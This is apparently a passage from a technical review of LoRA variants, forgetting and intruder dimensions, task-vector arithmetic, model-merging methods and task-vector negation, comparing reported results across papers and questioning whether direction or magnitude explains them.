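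Their results for Gemma-3-1B show how comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. At a rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, PiSSA scored 11.8 percent on maths and LoRA scored 7.0. At the best rate for each method, both higher than 0.00002, PiSSA scored 20.7 percent and LoRA 20.3, so nearly all of PiSSA's advantage disappeared.

DoRA did slightly better than LoRA on the same test, by an amount that depended on the batch size:

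| Batch size | LoRA, best rate | DoRA, best rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 20.00 | 20.96 |
| 64 | 20.46 | 20.82 |
| 128 | 20.32 | 20.33 |

Repeated runs typically differed by a few tenths of a point, so only the first gap looks like more than noise. Across ranks, DoRA's largest gains over LoRA were 1.1 points on maths and 0.95 on code, both at r = 8. On an instruction-following test with Qwen3-0.6B, DoRA scored 27.4 and LoRA 28.2. Lee and colleagues didn't rerun the LLaMA-7B experiment in which DoRA had led by 3.7 points, but the best current guess seems to be that DoRA gives a real gain of about one point at low rank and little elsewhere.

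He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, which covered 20 variants and more than 3,000 experiments. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA-GA beat LoRA by 64.1 to 52.8 at the lowest learning rate. When each method used its best learning rate, the top variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59 and plain LoRA scored 75.51. LoRA+ differs from LoRA only in B's learning rate, which is a change of step size. The study used a single random seed, so the 0.08 gap is meaningless.

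Lee and colleagues attribute the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the trained parameters change. Where the loss bends sharply, a long step overshoots. PiSSA starts at a point with about ten times LoRA's curvature, and on Qwen3-0.6B its best learning rate was about ten times lower. This fits the magnitude account, since a given change in A moves BA further when B is large. A result on Llama-2-7B fits less well. If PiSSA were only LoRA with longer steps, it should have been the first method to fail at high learning rates, but at a rate of 0.0011 it still scored about 27 on both maths and code, while every other method collapsed on at least one of them.

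There may also be exceptions. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, another method that starts from the gradient. Its designers swept the learning rate and still reported a gain of about two points. But step size explains most of the differences between these methods in accuracy on the task being trained.

### Equal accuracy, different forgetting

Two models with the same score on a new task can differ in how much they have forgotten, and the best evidence that direction matters comes from comparing such models. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. Matrices tuned with LoRA had strong singular vectors with low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix. The researchers called these intruder dimensions and found almost none after full fine-tuning.

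LoRA's update has rank at most r, so a single component σuvᵀ can be large. If σ is large enough and u is not close to any of the original singular vectors, u appears near the top of the new matrix's singular vectors as an intruder dimension. If σ is small, the component only tilts the existing singular vectors.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the small language model RoBERTa-base at several learning rates. They measured forgetting by the loss on text like the model's original training data. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with this loss. For LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

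In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, they also shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the effect was specific to the intruders' directions.

Intruders can't fully explain forgetting, however. After training on one task, full fine-tuning usually forgot more than LoRA at equal accuracy, even though it had almost no intruders. LoRA forgot more only at high learning rates. Counting intruders is also a crude measure. *VeFA* (2025) finds layers with a moderate number of intruders that hold a large share of the update, and the reverse.

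Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, asked how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. They multiply a trained update γBA (with γ = α/r) by a number s, and predict that the first intruder appears at

s* = θ/(γσ₁(BA))

where σ₁(BA) is the update's largest singular value and θ depends only on the singular values of W. This was right to within a factor of two for 82 percent of the matrices they scanned. That sounds better than it is, because guessing the median threshold of each trained adapter does equally well, although one has to run the scans to know the median. The formula's main uses are ranking the layers and estimating a safe strength before training.

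Their most informative experiment for the question of direction used artificial updates of equal norm, added to about 24 matrices in a Qwen model:

| Update | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Concentrated, unrelated to W's singular vectors | intruders in every matrix, typically at half strength |
| Spread over 16 directions, unrelated to W's singular vectors | intruders, but only at three times that strength |
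| Concentrated, along W's strongest singular vectors | no intruders |
| Spread out, along W's strongest singular vectors | no intruders |
| Concentrated, along W's weaker singular vectors | a new large singular value, but no intruder |

The updates all had the same norm, so the differences come from their direction and how concentrated they were. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over several hundred directions, so its largest component is less than 1 percent of the threshold.

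This experiment concerns only the weights. To test behaviour, Xie and Alanwar enlarged the update of a rank-256 LoRA on Mistral-7B only in the layers predicted to be above their thresholds. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) rose from 4.9 to 9,340. When they put the same total norm into the other layers, it rose to 39. Mistral is the extreme case, since the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5 on Qwen and Llama. The layers above the threshold might also be more fragile for some other reason.

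Even if the harm comes from particular directions, a developer can avoid much of it with a smaller update. Halving the learning rate on Mistral cut the share of layers with intruders from 91 to 27 percent, reduced the rise in perplexity caused by fine-tuning from 4.71 to 1.12, and raised the GSM8K score from 64.6 to 68.8. Setting a separate limit for each layer worked about as well as one uniform reduction of the same average size. On Qwen, where few layers had intruders to begin with, halving the rate brought almost no improvement.

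A smaller scaling factor is not always safer, though. Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruder dimensions and more forgetting with α = 8 than with α = 2r, at equal accuracy, even though α = 8 gives the smaller multiplier at any rank above 4. The updates trained with α = 8 used fewer effective directions.

Comparisons between LoRA variants support the same conclusion but don't separate the effect of direction from that of step size. In one set of tests in *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA, DoRA and OLoRA all had accuracies between 94.3 and 94.4 percent, with forgetting scores of 4.27, 4.31 and 11.90 respectively. DoRA's separate column lengths made almost no difference, while OLoRA, which starts from perpendicular directions computed from W, forgot nearly three times as much as LoRA. But Lee and colleagues found that OLoRA needs a learning rate about 18 times lower than LoRA's, so its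 steps may simply have been too large.

Forgetting becomes more serious when a model learns several tasks in a row. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that when the tasks' subspaces are far enough from parallel, raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 32 barely changes how much the model forgets. In that case, the paper's formula for forgetting depends only on the angle between the subspaces, although forgetting still varied by 10 to 19 percent on real benchmarks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low rank.

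## Adding task vectors: strength, overlap and conflict

Instead of training one model on several tasks in a row, a developer can train a separate copy on each task and add all the weight updates to the original. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, turned this into a general method. Their task vector is the whole model's weight update, written as one long vector:

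τ = θ_after − θ_before

To edit a model with weights θ, one computes

θ_new = θ + λτ

The scaling coefficient λ sets how far the weights move. If θ is the original weights and λ = 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. A negative λ subtracts the task vector, which weakens the model's performance on the task. For several tasks, τ is the sum of their task vectors, usually with a single λ for all. Fine-tuning fixes the direction of the edit, and the developer then chooses its magnitude by testing values of λ on held-out data. The models must have the same architecture, and in all of these experiments they also had the same starting weights.

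### Addition and analogy

The original experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and eight image-recognition tasks: cars, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two sets of digits and two sets of satellite images. Ilharco and colleagues compared each merged model with models fine-tuned on a single task. Models made by adding two task vectors kept an average of 98.9 percent of the single-task models' accuracy. The best model made from all eight kept 91.2 percent.

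Adding other people's task vectors to a model already fine-tuned for its task helped less. Across four text tasks, adding a vector chosen from 427 public models to a fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

They also combined task vectors by analogy. Suppose one has labelled Amazon reviews but only unlabelled Yelp reviews, and wants a model that recognises positive and negative Yelp reviews. One can take the vector for Amazon sentiment and add the difference between two vectors from plain text prediction:

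τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

For the smallest T5, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6 percent with the Amazon vector alone to 89.9 percent. Training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1 percent. For the largest T5, the gain was 0.1 points. The method needed two scaling coefficients, with more weight on the sentiment vector. An image version built "sketch of a lion" from sketched dogs, real lions and real dogs. It improved on the original model by an average of 3.4 points, about as much as collecting a hundred labelled examples.

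Task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with the largest cosines between related tasks, such as the two digit datasets. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that this is why the vectors can be added with little interference. The small cosines are weak evidence for that explanation, because unrelated vectors with millions of entries are nearly perpendicular anyway, and perpendicular vectors can still interfere.

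### Why addition can work

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds to the change almost linearly. If f(x; θ) is the output for input x, and the gradient g(x) measures how strongly each weight affects that output, then

f(x; θ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ) + τ₁·g(x) + τ₂·g(x)

Adding τ₂ is harmless for an input x from the first task if τ₂·g(x) is close to zero. The angle between τ₁ and τ₂ doesn't determine whether this is true. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if g(x) is (1, 1), each changes the output by 1.

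Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the linear explanation by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation. They did this in two ways, either after ordinary fine-tuning or before it, so that the linear version was the one that learned. They then added the vectors for the same eight tasks. On ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model they used, the original accuracy was 48.4 percent, and the merged models did as follows:

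| Model | Average accuracy | Share of specialists' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| Made linear after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| Fine-tuned in linear form | 76.5 | 85.4 |

Linearizing the model after fine-tuning reduced the accuracy lost when task vectors were added, but the single-task models were so much less accurate that the merged model was worse too. It scored 14 points below ordinary addition, so the linear approximation can't fully explain why ordinary addition works. Fine-tuning the model in linear form lost less accuracy in merging than ordinary fine-tuning and produced a more accurate merged model, though its lead in accuracy shrank from 5.1 points on the smallest model to 3.4 on the largest.

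Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, weight disentanglement, in which each task vector changes the output only for its own task's inputs. Adding τ₂ then leaves every answer on the first task unchanged, whether or not the network is linear. As they point out, this condition is equivalent to task arithmetic working perfectly, so it describes what has to be true more than it explains why. It also assumes that the tasks share no inputs, which is easier to ensure for images of cars and satellite images than for chatbot requests.

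One can measure interference between two task vectors by counting how often adding one task's vector changes a prediction on the other task. In tests on pairs of tasks, few predictions changed near the original weights, and many more changed once both scaling coefficients went above 1. Even vectors that combine well therefore do so only up to a certain magnitude.

Weight disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 from random weights produced single-task models that averaged 48.5 percent accuracy, but adding their task vectors gave a model with 5.5 percent, barely above the untrained network's 5.3 percent.

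### A proof for a small transformer

In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved when adding task vectors works for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task has two classes and one signal pattern μ. Each input is a list of vectors, some equal to μ, some to −μ and the rest irrelevant, and its class depends on whether μ or −μ is more common. The cosine α between two tasks' patterns fully describes how the tasks are related.

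They add the first task vector at full strength and the second with coefficient λ. If α is zero or positive, the merged model does both tasks well provided that

λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small constant. The more similar the tasks are, the less of the second vector the model needs. The possible error on the first task grows with λ, so λ can't be arbitrarily large either. If α is negative, no λ works for both tasks.

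Li and colleagues checked this on a real vision transformer that had to tell odd digits from even ones. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour was a helpful clue, and varied whether the clue had the same meaning in both tasks. The similarity in this table is the average cosine between the two specialists' outputs:

| Colour clue in the second task | Similarity | Best λ | First task | Second task |
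| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.16 | 1.4 | 91.8 (−3.1) | 88.4 (−5.7) |
| Same as in the first | 0.89 | 0.2 | 95.6 (0.0) | 92.5 (−3.2) |
| Reversed | −0.85 | 0.6 | 79.5 (−16.7) | 62.5 (−33.7) |

The numbers in brackets are the differences from the specialists. With the clue reversed, the best compromise scored only 12.5 points above guessing on the second task. The best λ was also far smaller for the two similar tasks than for the unrelated ones, as the formula predicts. When tasks contradict each other, the result therefore depends on the directions of their vectors, and no single magnitude can make up for the conflict.

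The proof assumes random starting weights. In an experiment by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, real vision transformers that started from random weights failed at task addition. The two results are compatible because the proof's inputs are already cleanly separated patterns, whereas a real network probably has to learn that separation in pretraining. A rank-one version of each update is enough in the proof because each task has a single pattern, so we can infer little from it about the rank that real tasks need.

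### When one task vector is much longer than the others

If two task vectors are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 6, their sum has length √37, or about 6.08. The merged update points in nearly the same direction as the long vector, with a cosine of 6/6.08, or about 0.99. Its cosine with the short vector is only 1/6.08, or about 0.16.

This happens easily. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on the eight image tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate produced task vectors five to seven times as long. They then merged one task's higher-rate vector with the other seven tasks' lower-rate vectors, repeated this for each task, and averaged the results.

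They tried several merging methods besides plain addition. TIES drops small and conflicting entries. TSV-M makes the singular vectors of different tasks perpendicular to each other. Iso-CTS evens out the singular values of the merged update, and WUDI searches for a merged update that limits interference. On ViT-B/32, the average accuracies were:

| Merging method | Equal learning rates | One vector too long | Too long, then repaired |
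| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain addition | 70.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| TSV-M | 83.3 | 72.2 | 82.9 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| WUDI | 85.5 | 49.2 | 84.4 |

Yoshida and colleagues describe the losses as up to 14 percent, but in their table WUDI loses 36 points. Iso-CTS loses only 3 points there and none on the largest CLIP model.

They explain the damage by the cosines. The merged update points along the long vector, so the model performs that vector's task and loses the others. On this account, direction carries the knowledge, and the short vector's direction has disappeared. This is not quite right, because the sum still contains the short vector at its full length. In the linear approximation, the long vector harms another task only through τ₂·g(x), its effect on that task's inputs, and a vector six times as long in the same direction has six times the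 effect. The shared λ probably makes matters worse, since a λ low enough to restrain the long vector also weakens the short ones.

The repair first shrinks the long vector to the average length of the others. Stretching the short ones would be much riskier. When Yoshida and colleagues multiplied single task vectors by 3, every specialist became worse at its own task than the original CLIP, whereas moderate shrinking did little harm and sometimes helped. After shrinking the long vector, they train that specialist for 500 steps to reproduce its earlier outputs on unlabelled images. The training barely changes the vector's length but can change its direction, so the recovery in the last column isn't purely an effect of magnitude.

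### Restoring the strength of a merged update

Merging can also make an update too weak. The average of eight perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 1/√8, or 35 percent, as long as each of them. *MAGIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the proof) corrects for this layer by layer. It measures how much the merged update and the specialists' updates each change a layer's output, then multiplies the merged model's change by the average ratio of the specialists' change to the merged one. One unlabelled example per task is enough. Another version rescales the weights instead, computing the factors from only the lengths and directions of the task vectors.

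Some layers tolerate little amplification, and they tend to be the same layers across tasks. MAGIC therefore scales the ten most sensitive layers only down and the others only up.

With both corrections, plain addition on the eight tasks rose from 69.1 to 78.9 percent. The methods that already outperformed plain addition gained less. TSV-M rose from 84.0 to 85.1 and Iso-CTS from 81.3 to 85.6. Li and colleagues also merged two 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, one tuned for maths and one for chat. Rescaling the weights raised the merged model's score from 43.8 to 51.1 on maths problems and from 42.6 to 51.2 on an instruction-following test.

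Some of the gain for plain addition may come from a poor starting point, because λ was fixed at 0.3 instead of tuned. The correction also multiplies different layers by different factors, which preserves each layer's direction but changes the direction of the model's weights taken as one long vector.

Rescaling the weights alone lowered Iso-CTS from 81.3 to 80.2 percent and Iso-C, a simpler relative, from 83.1 to 82.3. Iso-C's update looked too strong judging by the lengths of the weight vectors, but the layer outputs showed it was too weak. Rescaling the outputs alone raised Iso-C to 86.3 percent. The length of an update is only a rough guide to the size of its effect, which also depends on how well the update lines up with the inputs.

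### When task vectors pull in different directions

TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles conflict one weight at a time. It keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, typically the top 20 percent. For each weight, it then chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude across the tasks and averages only the entries with that sign. Suppose three task vectors have the entries 0.4, 0.2 and −0.5 for the same weight after trimming. Their plain sum is 0.1, because the entries nearly cancel out. TIES discards the −0.5 and averages the other two to get 0.3.

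*From Coefficients to Directions* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists plain addition at 70.8 percent and TIES at 75.1 percent on the eight tasks. But TIES was more sensitive to an overlong vector, losing 15 points in the experiments with unequal learning rates, compared with 7 for plain addition.

A sign conflict in one weight is a crude indicator of conflict between tasks, because the network uses whole matrices. Newer methods therefore compare the singular vectors of the updates. Chen and colleagues combine the strongest singular vectors from each task's update into one shared set, then project it onto a fixed pattern of vectors separated by equal angles that are as large as possible. Three such vectors would be 120 degrees apart. They chose this pattern because well-trained classifiers tend to arrange their classes in it without being forced to. They acknowledge that applying it to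 every weight matrix is an assumption.

This method scored 86.4 percent on the eight tasks with ViT-B/32, compared with 85.2 for TSV-M. With twenty tasks on the largest CLIP model, it scored 88.4, slightly below the best Iso variant's 88.9. It adds about a point to methods already far ahead of plain addition. These results also don't isolate the effect of direction, because the shared set keeps the singular vectors but drops the singular values, which evens out their strengths.

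In a typical task vector, a few singular values are much larger than the others, so merging can lose the weaker components. *DC-Merge*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, first evens out the singular values, in the simplest version by replacing them all with their average. It then expresses all the task vectors in one shared set of perpendicular directions, merges them there and converts the result back.

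This change of coordinates doesn't affect plain addition, because the sum of vectors is the same in any coordinates. The benefit must come from the mask, which deletes parts of the merged matrix before it is converted back. These are roughly the parts that map one task's input directions to another's output directions. The coordinates do matter with TIES, because its sign vote then applies to whole directions instead of single weights.

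On eight tasks with LoRA updates, DC-Merge kept 73.9 percent of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 72.7 for Iso-CTS, 62.1 for TIES and 61.7 for plain addition.

### Common and unique directions

Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, also begin with a shared set of perpendicular directions for each matrix. For direction v and task i with update Aᵢ, they compute the strength ‖Aᵢv‖, which is the size of the output that the update produces for the input v. If the strengths are similar across tasks, the direction is common. If one or a few tasks dominate, it is unique. This splits each task's update exactly into a common part C and a unique part R. They merge the common parts with any existing method and control the unique parts with a separate multiplier β. With plain addition, the merged update is

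λ(C₁ + C₂ + …) + β(R₁ + R₂ + …)

If β equals λ, this is ordinary task arithmetic. In effect, the method gives a small group of directions its own scaling coefficient.

For image models and the text classifier RoBERTa, a good default is β = 0, which deletes the unique parts. These parts make up less than 1 percent of the directions but roughly 12 to 20 percent of the updates' strength. Language models that generate text do better with β between 0.2 and 0.5, probably because their unique parts are much larger and contain skills needed for good performance.

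Wang and colleagues tested eleven models with four merging methods each and improved 42 of the 44 combinations. With plain addition, ViT-B/32 rose from 71.8 to 85.0 percent of specialist accuracy. The largest gain was 22.5 points, for TIES on the larger RoBERTa. On Llama and Gemma models merged from code, maths and multilingual specialists, no gain exceeded 4.3 points. Some of these models had less room to improve, since plain addition on Llama-3.1-8B already kept 93.7 percent.

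Accuracy depends on which directions the method weakens. On two models, Wang and colleagues compared their choice with an equal number of random directions and an equal number of the strongest directions. Accuracy on the two models was 59.2 and 65.6 percent with random directions, 73.8 and 81.1 percent with the strongest, and 76.5 and 81.7 percent with their method. Weakening the strongest directions therefore achieved most of the gain over random choices, and taking into account which directions the tasks share added another 2.7 and 0.6 points.

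### Whether these methods repair the same fault

*MAGIC* criticises earlier work for aligning directions while neglecting magnitude, and *From Coefficients to Directions* criticises earlier work for tuning magnitudes while overlooking direction. Both criticisms can be fair because they concern different methods, but they can't both identify the main cause of failure unless there is more than one main cause.

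The best evidence is an ablation in *DC-Merge*, where Zhang and colleagues applied the two halves of their method to plain addition separately. The figures are percentages of specialist accuracy on ViT-B/32 with LoRA updates:

| Change to plain addition | 8 tasks | 12 tasks | 16 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.7 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Even out the singular values | 69.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Merge in shared directions | 68.1 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
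| Both | 73.8 | 77.2 | 75.7 |

On eight tasks, changing the strength alone gains 7.4 points, changing the direction alone gains 6.4, and changing both gains 12.1, which is most of the sum. The combined gain is also most of the sum with twelve and sixteen tasks, so the two changes seem to fix mostly different problems. Changing the strength helped slightly more than changing the direction in all three cases, which is surprising because the paper presents direction as the key to merging.

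Zhang and colleagues base that conclusion on a different experiment with single task vectors. Accuracy fell steadily when they disturbed only the singular vectors, but stayed largely stable when they changed only the singular values. Even when they made all the singular values equal, each specialist kept between 87 and 99 percent of its accuracy on its own task.

This is consistent with the ablation, because a specialist on its own can tolerate large changes in the relative strengths of its pieces, while in a merged model those strengths also determine how much each task disturbs the others. In task arithmetic, a task vector's direction is the direction of the whole update treated as one long vector, and evening out the singular values changes it. For example, replacing singular values of 3 and 1 with 2 and 2 leaves the singular vectors the same but turns the long vector by about 27 degrees.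 The ablation therefore suggests that this overall direction can change a good deal without much harm, as long as the directions of the individual pieces do not. It doesn't show that the overall direction matters more than the magnitude.

Chen and colleagues report a cleaner test of direction in the last layer's outputs. They trained a rotation, which can't change lengths, for each task on top of a merged model with already tuned coefficients. Accuracy rose from 87.2 to 87.5 percent on six merged tasks and from 66.9 to 67.5 percent on two tasks outside the merge. They had already aligned the weights, though, so there may have been little left for the rotations to fix.

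No comparable test isolates the effect of overall length, since the repair in *DisTaC* includes some retraining. But it is hard to attribute the original damage to anything except the higher learning rate, and that damage also affected methods designed to fix direction. It is probably best to shrink any overlong task vector first and then deal with conflicting directions, though neither step is likely to be enough for tasks that truly contradict each other.

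### How training affects merging

Two specialists can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they merge. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the fine-tuning learning rate reduced the accuracy of merged models before it reduced that of the specialists. They also found that a task vector approaches its final direction early in fine-tuning. Vectors from a few hundred steps merged about as well as those from full training, so stopping early may keep them small in magnitude while using less compute.

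Label smoothing, a common technique that trains a classifier to be slightly unsure of its answers, can make specialist models merge badly. In experiments by Yoshida and colleagues, it barely changed the specialists' average accuracy, which was 89.8 percent instead of 89.9. But after merging by plain addition, accuracy fell from 70.4 to 51.0 percent, just above the original CLIP's 47.3. With the TSV-M merging method, it fell from 83.3 to 60.7. This is plausibly because a small disturbance from another task can more easily overturn an uncertain answer. Retraining the specialists to be more confident before merging brought accuracy with TSV-M back to 81.5 percent.

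LoRA updates are also harder to merge than those from full fine-tuning. On eight tasks with ViT-B/32, DC-Merge kept 93.6 percent of specialist accuracy after full fine-tuning and 73.9 percent after LoRA. Plain addition kept 76.6 and 61.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update has so few components that disturbing any of them does damage, whereas a full update has some redundancy. They propose training LoRA to spread its strength more evenly from the start, but did not test this.

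## Subtracting a task vector to remove a behaviour

To weaken a behaviour, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtract the resulting task vector from the original weights:

θ_new = θ − λτ

Subtracting a task vector moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. The edited model therefore lies on the line through the fine-tuned and original models, on the far side of the original. The developer trains the model only towards the behaviour and assumes that the opposite direction leads away from it.

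### What negation assumes

Subtracting the task vector τ removes a behaviour cleanly if three conditions hold, any of which can fail: the behaviour lies along τ, subtracting τ does roughly the opposite of adding it, and the model's other behaviours don't depend on τ.

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. For instance, training on toxic comments also teaches a model how long internet comments are and what people discuss in them, and subtracting the vector subtracts that too. *NegMerge* (2024) gives some evidence that parts of a task vector are unnecessary. The method takes several task vectors, keeps only the entries that have the same sign in all of them, sets the rest to zero, and subtracts the result. In its image-classification tests, forgetting improved as the method set more entries to zero.

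The task vector can also fail to capture much of the behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues found that negation lowered accuracy most on tasks where fine-tuning had raised it most. They suggest that when fine-tuning gains little, τ is a poor guide to what improves the behaviour, so subtracting it is not a reliable way to weaken the behaviour. For example, negation worked less well on recognising celebrities, where fine-tuning had helped only slightly. This limits the method for removing unwanted behaviours that a model already shows strongly, because fine-tuning has little left to add.

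The assumption of symmetry holds exactly in the linear approximation, where subtracting λτ changes the output for an input x by −λτ·g(x). It can fail when the output is nonlinear in the weights. For example, if the output depends on a weight w through w², and w starts at 0, adding 1 and subtracting 1 have the same effect.

As with addition, τ·g(x) has to be close to zero on the inputs of other behaviours, which is unlikely when two tasks use the same knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this on their coloured digits by trying to remove a second task from a model that had learned a first. When colour was no clue in the second task, subtracting 0.6 times the second task's vector cut accuracy on that task to 50.3 percent, which is chance level, and left accuracy on the first at 95.0 percent. When colour was the same clue in both tasks, the best amount to subtract was zero, and accuracy on the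 second task stayed at 90.5 percent because the model could solve it with what it had learned from the first.

### The original experiments

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on CLIP with the same eight image tasks they had used for addition. Their control task was ImageNet, a large test of everyday object recognition. For each task, they tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the highest one that preserved at least 95 percent of the original ImageNet accuracy. They compared negation with using a random vector that matched τ's length in each layer, and with gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to do worse on the task.

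| Edit | Target: ViT-B/32 | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: ViT-L/14 | Control: ViT-B/32 | Control: ViT-B/16 | Control: ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.3 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 16.3 |
| Random vector | 45.7 | 53.1 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 72.9 |
| Negated task vector | 24.0 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 72.9 |

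On ViT-L/14, the largest model, negation lowered average target accuracy by 45.8 points, while the random vector lowered it by 3.9. The effect of negation varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4 to 2.7 percent, but accuracy on scenes fell only from 68.3 to 50.8. Scenes resemble ImageNet pictures, so Ilharco and colleagues checked whether overlap with ImageNet, the control task, was limiting λ. Removing the overlapping ImageNet classes made little difference.

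They also tried to make GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, less toxic. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments, subtracted the task vector, and had a classifier judge 1,000 generated texts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text served as the control, and λ was the largest value that raised it by no more than 0.5. For GPT-2 Large the results were:

| Edit | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
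| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
| Random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Negation did better on both measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. Its effect was weaker on the smaller models, where toxic outputs fell from 4.3 to 1.8 percent on GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 percent on GPT-2 Small. The random vector gave 3.2 percent on GPT-2 Small. With 1,000 texts, the difference between 2.5 and 3.2 percent is only seven texts, which could easily be chance.

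### Whether magnitude sets the side effects

On ViT-L/14, the random vector and the negated vector both lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. This suggests that the direction of the edit determines the targeted effect, while its magnitude determines much of the side effect. Ilharco and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and their other results support only the claim about direction.

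On the two smaller CLIP models, the random vector lowered control accuracy by 1.9 and 2.3 points, and the negated vector lowered it by 2.5 and 2.9. The rule for choosing λ pushes every edit towards the same control score. Ilharco and colleagues used the random vector "in the same way" as the task vectors, which probably means they chose its λ by the same rule. If so, the rule partly explains why the drops are similar, and the two edits may have had different magnitudes.

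Individual results also break the pattern and show that side effects depend partly on direction. For handwritten digits on ViT-L/14, control accuracy was 74.9 with the negated vector and 72.8 with the random one. The negated vector's result is well above the 95 percent limit, so its λ had probably reached the maximum of 1. The random vector would then have been no longer than the negated one, yet it reduced control accuracy by over four times as much. The reverse happened with GPT-2 Large, where the random vector left perplexity unchanged and the negated one raised it by the full 0.5 allowed.

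There is better evidence that direction determines the targeted effect. Ilharco and colleagues plotted target accuracy against control accuracy as λ increased. Task vectors at first reduced target accuracy faster than control accuracy. Random vectors reduced both more or less together, and no value of λ gave low target accuracy with high control accuracy.

Magnitude explains much of gradient ascent's poor results, though, because the tables compare negation at a chosen λ with gradient ascent at full strength. When Ilharco and colleagues moved only part of the way from the original model to the gradient-ascent model, control accuracy largely recovered, and the trade-off was better than with negation. Gradient ascent also doesn't assume symmetry, because it finds a direction that actually weakens the behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues recommend this scaled-down version for models that already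 show the unwanted behaviour strongly.

### How the effect changes with λ

Park and Cho (2026) give the most detailed recent measurements of λ in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, but they subtract a record of how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary task vector. They take a set of images and class names and measure how much fine-tuning changes the cosine between the model's vector for each image and its vector for each name. The resulting table has the same shape for any model, so they can measure it on one model, reverse its sign, and look for an edit that produces the reversed changes in another. Ordinary negation, by contrast, requires the vector and the edited model to share an architecture and starting weights.

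In their main method, the edit is a single matrix A, which they compute by least squares and fold into the last layer W of the second model:

W′ = (I + λA)W

Here A already includes the reversed sign. The method needs unlabelled images from the unwanted task, whereas ordinary negation needs no data once τ exists. Park and Cho tested six CLIP-like models on the same eight tasks, using the other five models as sources for each one. At λ = 0.5, the edit lowered scores by an average of 23.0 points on the target task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 (small everyday images) and 1.7 on ImageNet. At λ = 1, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points.

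They took λ further on four of the six models. These are the points lost:

| λ | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 32.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 42.8 | 50.0 |

Beyond λ = 1 the edit is no longer selective. Increasing λ from 1 to 2 removes another 10 points from the target but 13 and 16 from the controls. Up to λ = 1, each doubling of λ roughly quadruples the ImageNet loss but less than doubles the targeted effect. The side effect would grow with the square of λ in this way if the controls depended on τ mainly through curvature. That would also explain why both adding and subtracting τ lowered ImageNet accuracy in the original CLIP experiments. In the linear approximation, one of them should have raised it.

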